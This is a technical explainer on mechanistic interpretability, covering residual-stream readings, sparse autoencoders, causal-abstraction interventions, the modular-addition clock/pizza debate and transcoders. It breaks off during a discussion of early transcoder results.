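# Reading residual-stream states versus explaining the computation between layers

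## The residual stream, and why interpretability tools read it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Nobody can tell how the model will arrive at an answer just by looking at these numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of a model's internal computations, including the parameters and the activations, which are the numbers they produce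 as the model processes a text.

Many interpretability tools read a model's activations in one place, the residual stream. This is the vector (a list of numbers) that a transformer holds for each piece of the text between one layer and the next. Such a tool may indicate that, halfway through the model, the vector carries the idea of France, or of a bug in some computer code. This tells us what is present at that point, but the steps of the model's algorithm happen inside the layers, which turn one set of vectors into the next. Whether knowing what is present amounts to knowing the steps is an open question. It matters in practice because many researchers hope that evidence from inside a model will reveal dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs miss.

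### One layer of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers have studied more than almost any other, this vector has 768 entries and then goes through 12 layers. In large models it can have tens of thousands of entries. If x stands for the vectors at all token positions, a layer does two things in order:

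x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to what is already there, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the original embedding plus the output of every attention layer and every MLP on the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. (The two equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that comes before each sublayer. For any fixed input it amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant.)

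A layer boundary is the point where x″ is complete and the next layer takes it as input. The model's state at a boundary is the vector at one position or the vectors at all positions. At the final boundary, a matrix called the unembedding turns each position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The MLP has a short formula:

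MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a wider hidden layer, whose entries are the neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer it is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₂ then maps the result back to the width of the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which each neuron responds to one pattern in the incoming vector and adds one fixed vector to the output, scaled by how well the pattern matches. Because of σ, the output is not a simple weighted sum of the input. For example, two inputs that each leave a neuron at zero may activate it when added together.

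An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head has four matrices, which one can call Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output). For a position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix what it takes from those positions:

score of j for i = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √d

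aᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores, over all j ≤ i

output at i = sum over j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ OVxⱼ

Here d is the head's own working dimension, often 64 or 128, and the table of weights aᵢⱼ is the attention pattern. Q and K enter only through the product QᵀK, called the head's QK circuit, which determines how much position i draws from position j. V and O enter only through the product OV, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from position j and in what form it adds the copy at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. For example, a head's QK circuit might make it attend from a pronoun to the most recent name in the text, while its OV circuit copies over whether that name is singular or plural. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, but the pattern itself is not a linear function of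 them.

### What passes through a boundary

Since a head at position i reads every position up to i, the vector at one position holds only part of the information available to the model there. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the vector as encoding "everything the model has computed about the current token", which is too strong because the model may already have erased something it computed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear parts of the stream by reading information and adding its negative. A later head may also fetch, from an earlier position, information that the current vector never held. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this ability of attention heads to recover information many layers after another component wrote it at a different token.

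Anyone who has the state at all positions at one layer boundary, together with the weights of the later layers, can calculate the model's predictions for that text exactly, without seeing the text. This is possible because each later layer's only input is the state passed on by the layer before it. Continuing the text also requires the states at the boundaries below, because each added token starts at the first layer, and the attention heads in each layer read the earlier positions' states at that same depth.

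The bottleneck argument for reading the stream rests on this fact. Every result that a later layer uses must pass through the stream, and the stream is narrow. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (3,072 against 768 in GPT-2 Small). Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these neurons must communicate through the stream with about as many in later layers. A researcher who wants to catch whatever the model passes forward can therefore examine one fairly small object instead of a long series of much larger ones.

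The same figures can also be used to argue against reading the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues coined the term "bottleneck activations" for vectors like these and expected them to be unusually hard to interpret, because so many components must share so few dimensions. They therefore preferred to study "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, which measures how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote.

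The bottleneck argument is sound as a claim about information, since the state at all positions is sufficient for everything the later layers do with the text. It does not follow that a good enough account of what the states contain also explains how the model computes, though people who rely on state readings often infer this. In the calculation above, the person predicted the output from the state by running the later layers, and could have done so without understanding any of them.

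### Reading a state

A state reading is any method of describing what a state contains. The units of the description are called features, and ideally each is one concept, such as "this text is in French". Every state reading has to allow for possible superposition, the storing of more features than a vector has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple model in which the vector is a sum of directions, one per feature, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up traces of the others.

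If features are rare, this loses little information. Suppose a single number carries two features, one of which pushes it up and the other down. If the two seldom occur together, a positive value indicates one feature and a negative value the other. A decoder that sets values of the wrong sign to zero for each feature then recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance. It is still a hypothesis that large language models store their features this way. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise where features do not outnumber neurons.

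The linear probe is the oldest of the common readings. A researcher collects states from texts with known labels and trains a simple classifier, g(Wx + b), to predict the label from the state x. For instance, a probe might use the vector at a word to predict whether the word is a noun. High accuracy means that a linear readout can recover the information from the state, but possibly only through something correlated with it. Some parts of speech are more frequent than others, so a probe for nouns may in fact pick up word frequency. Later layers may also never use the information, and Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing as one case.

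The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts only on the final state, to a state from the middle of the model to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, the lens may show the token C entering the top twenty at layer 6 and ranking first by the end. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the stream shifts the final state, at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer, which approximates the effect of all the remaining layers. When they asked Claude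 Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

This lens goes further than a probe because it captures part of a state's effect on later computation. But it measures that effect as an average tendency, over many contexts, to make the model say a word. It doesn't show the steps by which the later layers process the state on a particular prompt.

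Probes need a concept that the researcher has named in advance, and the lenses in their basic form are limited to single tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither restriction. It is a small network that turns a state x into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of the corresponding directions, which are the columns of a matrix D. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large number of states:

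loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = σ(Wx + b)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers would prefer to minimise L0, the average number of features active at once, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the loss without becoming sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. After training, a researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

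In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained twelve sparse autoencoders, one per layer, each with about 25,000 features for the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. One layer 2 feature promotes the first names of presidents. The average number of features active on each token (L0) ranged from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. Replacing the real state with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, so the features captured most, but not all, of the information the model uses for prediction.

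Bloom chose the stream because it holds "the total sum of previous output", much the same reason as for the logit lens, and because one could trace how features at one layer develop from features at earlier ones. The stream also takes less compute to decompose than an MLP's hidden layer, because it is narrower and an SAE grows with the width of the vector it reconstructs. If several layers each contribute part of a feature, the parts combine only in the stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features on the middle-layer stream. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) still uses the stream, with SAEs after every layer of GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models.

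### From presence to use

A reading by itself is a correlation, so to learn whether the model uses what a reading finds, researchers change an internal value during a run and see what depends on it. The study of narrative mechanisms, for example, subtracts the contribution of chosen SAE features from the stream at every position and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Gurnee and colleagues swap the strengths of two words in the Jacobian lens. In a summary of that work, Anthropic explains that once the concept "France" is in the stream in this form, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

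If the output changes after such an intervention, something downstream depends on the altered direction. We still don't know which heads or neurons depend on it or what operation they carry out, because the change passes through all the later layers before reaching the output. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the representation up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe is near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

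SAEs have a limitation that better training would not remove. As *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, the loss concerns the activations of one layer in isolation, "with no reference to the maps that produced it or will consume it". It does not reward a feature for matching a step that some MLP or head takes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that sparse dictionary methods decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, and that the mechanisms themselves need further analysis. Lining up the SAEs of successive layers is also harder than it sounds. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025) trained a single SAE on all layers. Because information persists in the stream, a feature was expected to switch on at some layer and stay on, but individual features were often active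 at only one layer for a given token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, so that they could trace the direct effect of one feature on another.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the US state that contains Dallas, and a tool correctly reads "Texas" from the residual stream at a middle layer, though the word isn't in the prompt. The researcher now knows that the model has identified the state by that layer, but not how. An MLP may have produced "Texas" from "Dallas" at an earlier position and an attention head then moved it to the position being read, or the model may have computed it there. The reading also doesn't show whether a later layer uses "Texas" to find "Austin" or whether the model reaches the answer by another route and leaves "Texas" unused.

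## Why a complete record of states does not fix the algorithm

Suppose that one step inside a model reads two numbers, a and b, from the residual stream and writes a single number back. Here are two small networks that could carry out this step:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

g(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b)

If a and b are always 0 or 1, for instance because each marks whether some feature is present, both networks compute the logical AND. They return 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They differ only on values in between:

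| Inputs (a, b) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The states before and after the step are the same for f and g on all four binary inputs, so even a perfectly accurate record of them can't distinguish the two networks. But the networks compute the answer differently. The network f adds the inputs and keeps whatever exceeds 1, while g takes a and subtracts the amount by which a exceeds b, which for non-negative inputs leaves the smaller of the two. A researcher can tell them apart by setting both inputs to 0.5 during a run, or by looking at the weights, since f has one neuron and g has two.

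A difference that never shows up in the data is still worth knowing about, because people want explanations of a model largely to predict what it will do in untried cases. An unfamiliar text might leave both features half active, and then f would treat the pair as absent while g would pass on half of it. Further training could also give a and b values they never had before.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

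In the AND example, the researcher knew which two numbers the step uses. In a real model, researchers have to find them first, often with an SAE trained on one layer's activations alone. In January 2025, critics of this practice argued, using four examples, that it will tend to find features of the activations, which are directions that summarise how the vectors are distributed. These may differ from features of the model, which are the units that the model's later steps operate on.

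Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in its data lies on one complicated curve. The model never learned to use this and processes x and y as if they were independent. The curve still appears in the activations, because activations are transformed inputs, and an analyst could easily mistake it for something the model represents. Real text is full of regularities that a model of limited size can't have learned, so the model's activations probably contain a good deal of unused structure like this.

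An SAE can also find the right structure but divide it wrongly. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features may cover it with 500 short segments. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer do something like this with the curve that encodes a token's position in the text. But the model may use only 100 directions, spaced more coarsely than the SAE's along most of the curve but more finely along a few stretches that matter for later computation. That layer's activations don't show which stretches those are.

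In the colour and shape example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", so two features are active for every object and L0 is 2. It could also learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so L0 is 1. The training objective rewards sparsity, so it favours the combinations, and changing the size of the sparsity penalty probably won't help.

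The error can also go the other way. If k colours and k shapes were present at once, separate features would give an L0 of 2k, while combinations would give k². With k = 3, L0 would be 6 for separate features and 9 for combinations, so sparsity would favour separate features even if the later layers used the combinations. In both cases the SAE finds the sparser description, which may not be the one the model uses.

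In the last example, an MLP with ten neurons takes a single number x and approximates x² by a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations, the direction of the output weights. The nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of the approximation. An SAE trained on the ten activations will pick directions that describe how they vary with x, and probably none of these will be the one that gives x². In this small network, anyone can find the right direction from the output weights. Finding the right directions would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions of this kind, each spread over ten neurons, and write the results into a stream of 10,000 dimensions.

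The gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations recovers the missing direction, because it always points along that direction. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation, so it depends on what the next step does with the activations, and the activations alone don't contain that information. An SAE on the residual stream after the layer has the opposite problem, since it might well find x² itself but not the ten neurons that produced it.

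Defenders of activation-based methods made two main replies. The first was that interventions can test whether the model uses a feature. This works well in the case of the unused curve, because a researcher can push the state off the curve, and nothing special will happen if the model treats x and y as independent. The second was that a readable set of features has value even if the model divides things differently. Learning that a model represents red squares is informative, and a researcher can add up the downstream effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red".

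The critics answered that the second reply would justify using the raw neurons, which represent the activations without any error and can be combined to give every feature of the model. The difficulty is finding the right combinations, and if that takes information from later layers, decomposing one layer in isolation is not enough. On interventions, they noted that editing a direction close to the model's real feature would also change the output, so a successful edit doesn't show that the direction is the real feature. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that an SAE has found the model's own units. It is weaker against the modest claim, since a list of labelled concepts is plainly easier to work with than 768 raw numbers. The critics themselves conceded that their argument was not conclusive.

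### What an intervention can establish

Many researchers treat a successful intervention as the evidence that settles what a model computes. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which concerns whether the network's internal values can be translated into the variables of a simpler algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates two requirements. Observational consistency requires that the network's hidden values be enough to infer the algorithm's. Intervention consistency requires that changing a value in the network and then translating the result give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

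Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a network that has to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on two inputs, copies the part of the state that supposedly records whether the first pair matches from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Earlier experiments had found no set of neurons that passed this test, but researchers could locate and swap the intermediate results after rotating the hidden layer's coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, which might be rotations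 only, all linear maps, or something wider.

The choice of class turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation may be any invertible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, as is true of text.
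- Different inputs always leave different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each output that the task requires.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The rough explanation is that if every input produces a different state, an unrestricted translation can identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer. The translation then does the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

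The experiments went beyond the theorem, because they succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear translations for this task on Pythia language models whose weights were still random, and the swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time. But the translations failed on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training, so a test on new material can expose some false alignments. Linear translations came close to a perfect alignment only in the trained model. However, the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to require linear translations, so a researcher who does is making an assumption about how networks store information.

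Even a linear translation can misrepresent the algorithm. The main example in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a model that stores a subject's gender along one direction, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and uses a perpendicular direction to choose between singular and plural verbs. Gender has no influence on the verb. Suppose the search for a translation finds the direction halfway between the two. If a researcher takes the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman and puts it into a sentence about a man, the state moves by 1 along the gender direction and by 1 along the verb direction. The movement along the verb direction may be enough to change "is" to "are". It would then wrongly appear that the model makes verbs plural for feminine subjects. *Parasite Features* reports finding such a translation in Pythia-1B.

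That rule is too absurd to mislead anyone, but the other case is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. The algorithm adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one, and a slightly stretched rotation located such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the variable's value changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the whole two-dimensional plane that held the supposed variable only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this doesn't prove that the plane is unused, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use it to add.

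Interventions remain much better evidence than readings. They separate f from g immediately because the researcher sets a and b directly. In a large model, however, the researcher first has to search for the directions to change, and a search that rewards the predicted effect may create a route from input to output that the model never uses on its own. A successful swap is therefore more convincing if the same direction is also necessary for the task and the effect holds on new inputs.

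### The clock and the pizza

Researchers studying modular addition had every state and weight of a very small network and still disagreed about its algorithm. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as when three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with p = 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to weigh all positions equally. In both kinds, the embeddings usually arranged the numbers in circles, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/p. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks then used the circles in different ways.

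On their account, the networks with ordinary attention run the "clock" algorithm, which an earlier study had described. It adds the two angles to get the answer. This requires multiplication, since cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and attention can multiply. The networks with fixed attention run a "pizza" algorithm instead. They average the two vectors, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet.

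The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula implies that the network's confidence should depend on how far apart a and b are, as it did in the network with fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The pizza algorithm also makes the gradients of the scores with respect to the two inputs equal. The average similarity of these gradients was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. The circular embeddings looked much the same in both networks, so the evidence for two algorithms came from the networks' outputs and gradients.

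In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency w narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and several groups together single out one.

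In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm never arises in ordinary training. They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons, just after attention, in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If a network runs the clock algorithm, the points for all pairs (a, b) should lie on the edge of a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc in both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

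I find this argument the more persuasive of the two because it tests a definite prediction about a particular vector. Still, the new account hasn't replaced the old one. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as running the clock algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as alternative solutions, though it also mentions the unified account.

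This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what counts as the same algorithm. The networks f and g run the same algorithm if "compute AND" is a detailed enough description, and different ones if the intermediate steps matter. We cannot tell from any record of states how much detail a person needs. However, looking at a vector further inside the layer than the embeddings helped settle the factual part.

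### Matching after every step

This suggests that comparing states at more points could answer the whole argument from ambiguity. Olah (2025) gives sorting as an example in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Many different algorithms turn the same jumbled list into the same sorted one, but if two of them also agree on the contents of memory after every computational step, they are probably the same algorithm.

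Take selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place, and insertion sort, which moves each number leftwards past any larger ones. Starting from the list 2, 3, 1, they proceed as follows:

selection sort: 2 3 1 → 1 3 2 → 1 2 3

insertion sort: 2 3 1 → 2 1 3 → 1 2 3

The first and last states are the same for both methods, but the middle states differ. One list may not be enough to tell the methods apart, though. Starting from 3, 1, 2, both methods go through 1, 3, 2 to 1, 2, 3. They differ only in which numbers they compare, and comparing numbers does not change the list. Olah's requirement therefore has to cover many inputs and all of the memory that the program uses.

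Recording the neurons as well as the states at the boundaries also separates the AND networks. The input (1, 0) is enough, because the single neuron in f is at 0 while both neurons in g are at 1 and cancel out. If the record also includes the sums that enter each neuron, W₁x + b₁, for states that vary in every direction, linear regression recovers W₁ and b₁ exactly, which determines what the neurons compute. But if a and b were always equal in the data, even this record couldn't distinguish a neuron whose input is a + b from one whose input is 2a.

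Olah's argument is right about records this fine, and it holds to some extent for coarser ones. The states of a trained model vary far more than the four inputs of the AND example, so they rule out more rival mechanisms than that example might suggest. But state readings usually stop at layer boundaries, and a layer is a much bigger step than a swap in a sorting program. Even in GPT-2 Small, 12 attention heads and thousands of neurons act between consecutive boundaries. With enough neurons, a single MLP can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, so the computation within one layer need not be simple. Both f and g fit inside one MLP. Olah also accepts that a single step leaves room for divergence, citing a transcoder that memorises a repeated input.

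Matching states, even at finer checkpoints, also can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same states. Describing a vector as "red" plus "square" instead of "red square" doesn't change the vector at any checkpoint, so both descriptions match. To choose between them, we have to find out what the next step reads from the vector.

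## Crossing an MLP: from sparse autoencoders to transcoders

One way to find out what an MLP reads from the residual stream is to train one SAE on its input vectors and another on its output vectors. This gives the researcher labelled features on both sides of the MLP. Working out which input features produce which output features is hard, because the links between them change from prompt to prompt.

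A single neuron shows why. Suppose it computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), where f₁ and f₂ are the activations of two input features, and f₁ is 0.5 in two different prompts. In one prompt f₂ is 0, so the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. A small change in f₁ doesn't change the output, so the link from f₁ to the output has strength 0. In the other prompt f₂ is 1, so the neuron outputs 0.5. A small change in f₁ changes the output by the same amount, so the link has strength 1. Averaging over prompts doesn't help. If f₂ is 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest, the average strength is 0.5, which is wrong for every prompt.

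In a real MLP, an SAE feature usually depends on a great many neurons, and the strength of a link is a sum over all of them:

link from i to j = sum over neurons n of (eⱼ · wₙ) σ′ₙ (vₙ · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of input feature i, vₙ is neuron n's input weight vector, wₙ is its output weight vector, and eⱼ is the second SAE's encoder direction for feature j. These are the same for every prompt, but σ′ₙ, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, depends on the whole incoming vector. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so a ReLU MLP as wide as GPT-2 Small's would have 3,072 slopes that can each change between prompts.

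Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a researcher who finds, on one prompt, that an input feature for Polish surnames helps to activate an output feature. From the link measured on that prompt, the researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the output feature, or whether there are prompts in which the Polish feature is on and the output feature stays off.

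### Circuits from gradients

One can still measure the links on a chosen set of prompts, though they may not hold on others. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, and treated each feature at each token position as a node in a graph.

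To find the nodes that matter for choosing between "is" and "are", they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The exact method would be to copy one feature's activation from the second run into the first and see how much the output measure m = log P(are) − log P(is) changes. Repeating this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

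effect of a feature ≈ (slope of m with respect to its activation) × (activation in second run − activation in first run)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. It was too low for the earliest parts of the model, so Marks and colleagues used slopes from ten points between the two activations. A similar calculation gives the strength of the links between features.

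Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours the features, however, because the graph also includes error nodes. Each error node holds what one SAE failed to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance, and removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also labelled one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". It contained features for the subject's number, features that detect the clause boundary, and features that promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit had 86 nodes and recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance.

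Such circuits can be useful even when incomplete. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as features promoting language associated with women. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

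This method can therefore show that a feature before an MLP influences a feature after it on a given set of sentences. It doesn't show how the MLP connects the two, and the links it finds might differ on another set of sentences.

### Replacing the MLP

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP with a network that is easier to trace. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes fitting a replacement network of some kind as the dominant remedy for MLPs whose neurons are hard to interpret. The formulas for an SAE and a transcoder are almost the same:

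SAE: z = ReLU(Wx + b), loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

transcoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b), loss = ‖MLP(x) − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

(Both usually add a constant vector to Dz, left out here.) For the transcoder, x is the MLP's input, and the target is the MLP's output instead of x itself. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W) that determines when it is active and a decoder vector (a column of D) that it adds to the stream. The transcoder is itself an MLP, usually much wider than the original but with few hidden units active at once.

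If feature i belongs to one layer's transcoder and feature j to a later one, the direct contribution of i to j is

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the encoder vector of feature j. Suppose the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.8. In a prompt where zᵢ is 5, feature i adds 4 to the sum inside feature j's ReLU. In a prompt where zᵢ is 1, it adds 0.8. Only the source activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed, and a researcher can calculate it from the weights without running the model at all.

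A transcoder also contains a ReLU. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which developed transcoders at about the same time, argues that this nonlinearity is acceptable, unlike the MLP's, because a transcoder's units are sparse and interpretable. One can therefore stop at each unit and ask what activated it, which is rarely informative for an MLP's neurons. For the neuron from the beginning of this section, a transcoder could have a feature with weight 1 on f₁, weight 1 on f₂ and bias −1. The link from f₁ to this feature always has strength 1, and the condition that f₂ must also be present has moved into the feature's threshold. The computation now takes place inside a unit that a person can label, though it is no simpler than before.

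The formula has limits even if the transcoder is perfect. It covers only the direct path through the stream at one token position. Dunefsky and colleagues extended it to paths through attention heads, but only by taking the attention pattern as given. The fixed part can also mislead on its own. Because of superposition, the decoder vector of one feature may overlap with the encoder vector of an unrelated one, so their dot product can be large even if the two features are never active in the same text.

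Still, the fixed part often makes sense. Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

### Early results

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which were small models even in 2024. They wanted to know whether using transcoders meant giving up readable features, so they took 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, shuffled them, and rated each one without knowing where it came from:

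| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to understand, but they don't seem to be harder. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context. In a separate comparison with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, transcoders with the same sparsity preserved the model's predictions at least as well. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

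A harder exercise was to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. One feature in GPT-2 Small had links back to features for semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. From these links, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations, like the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The texts that activated it most confirmed this.

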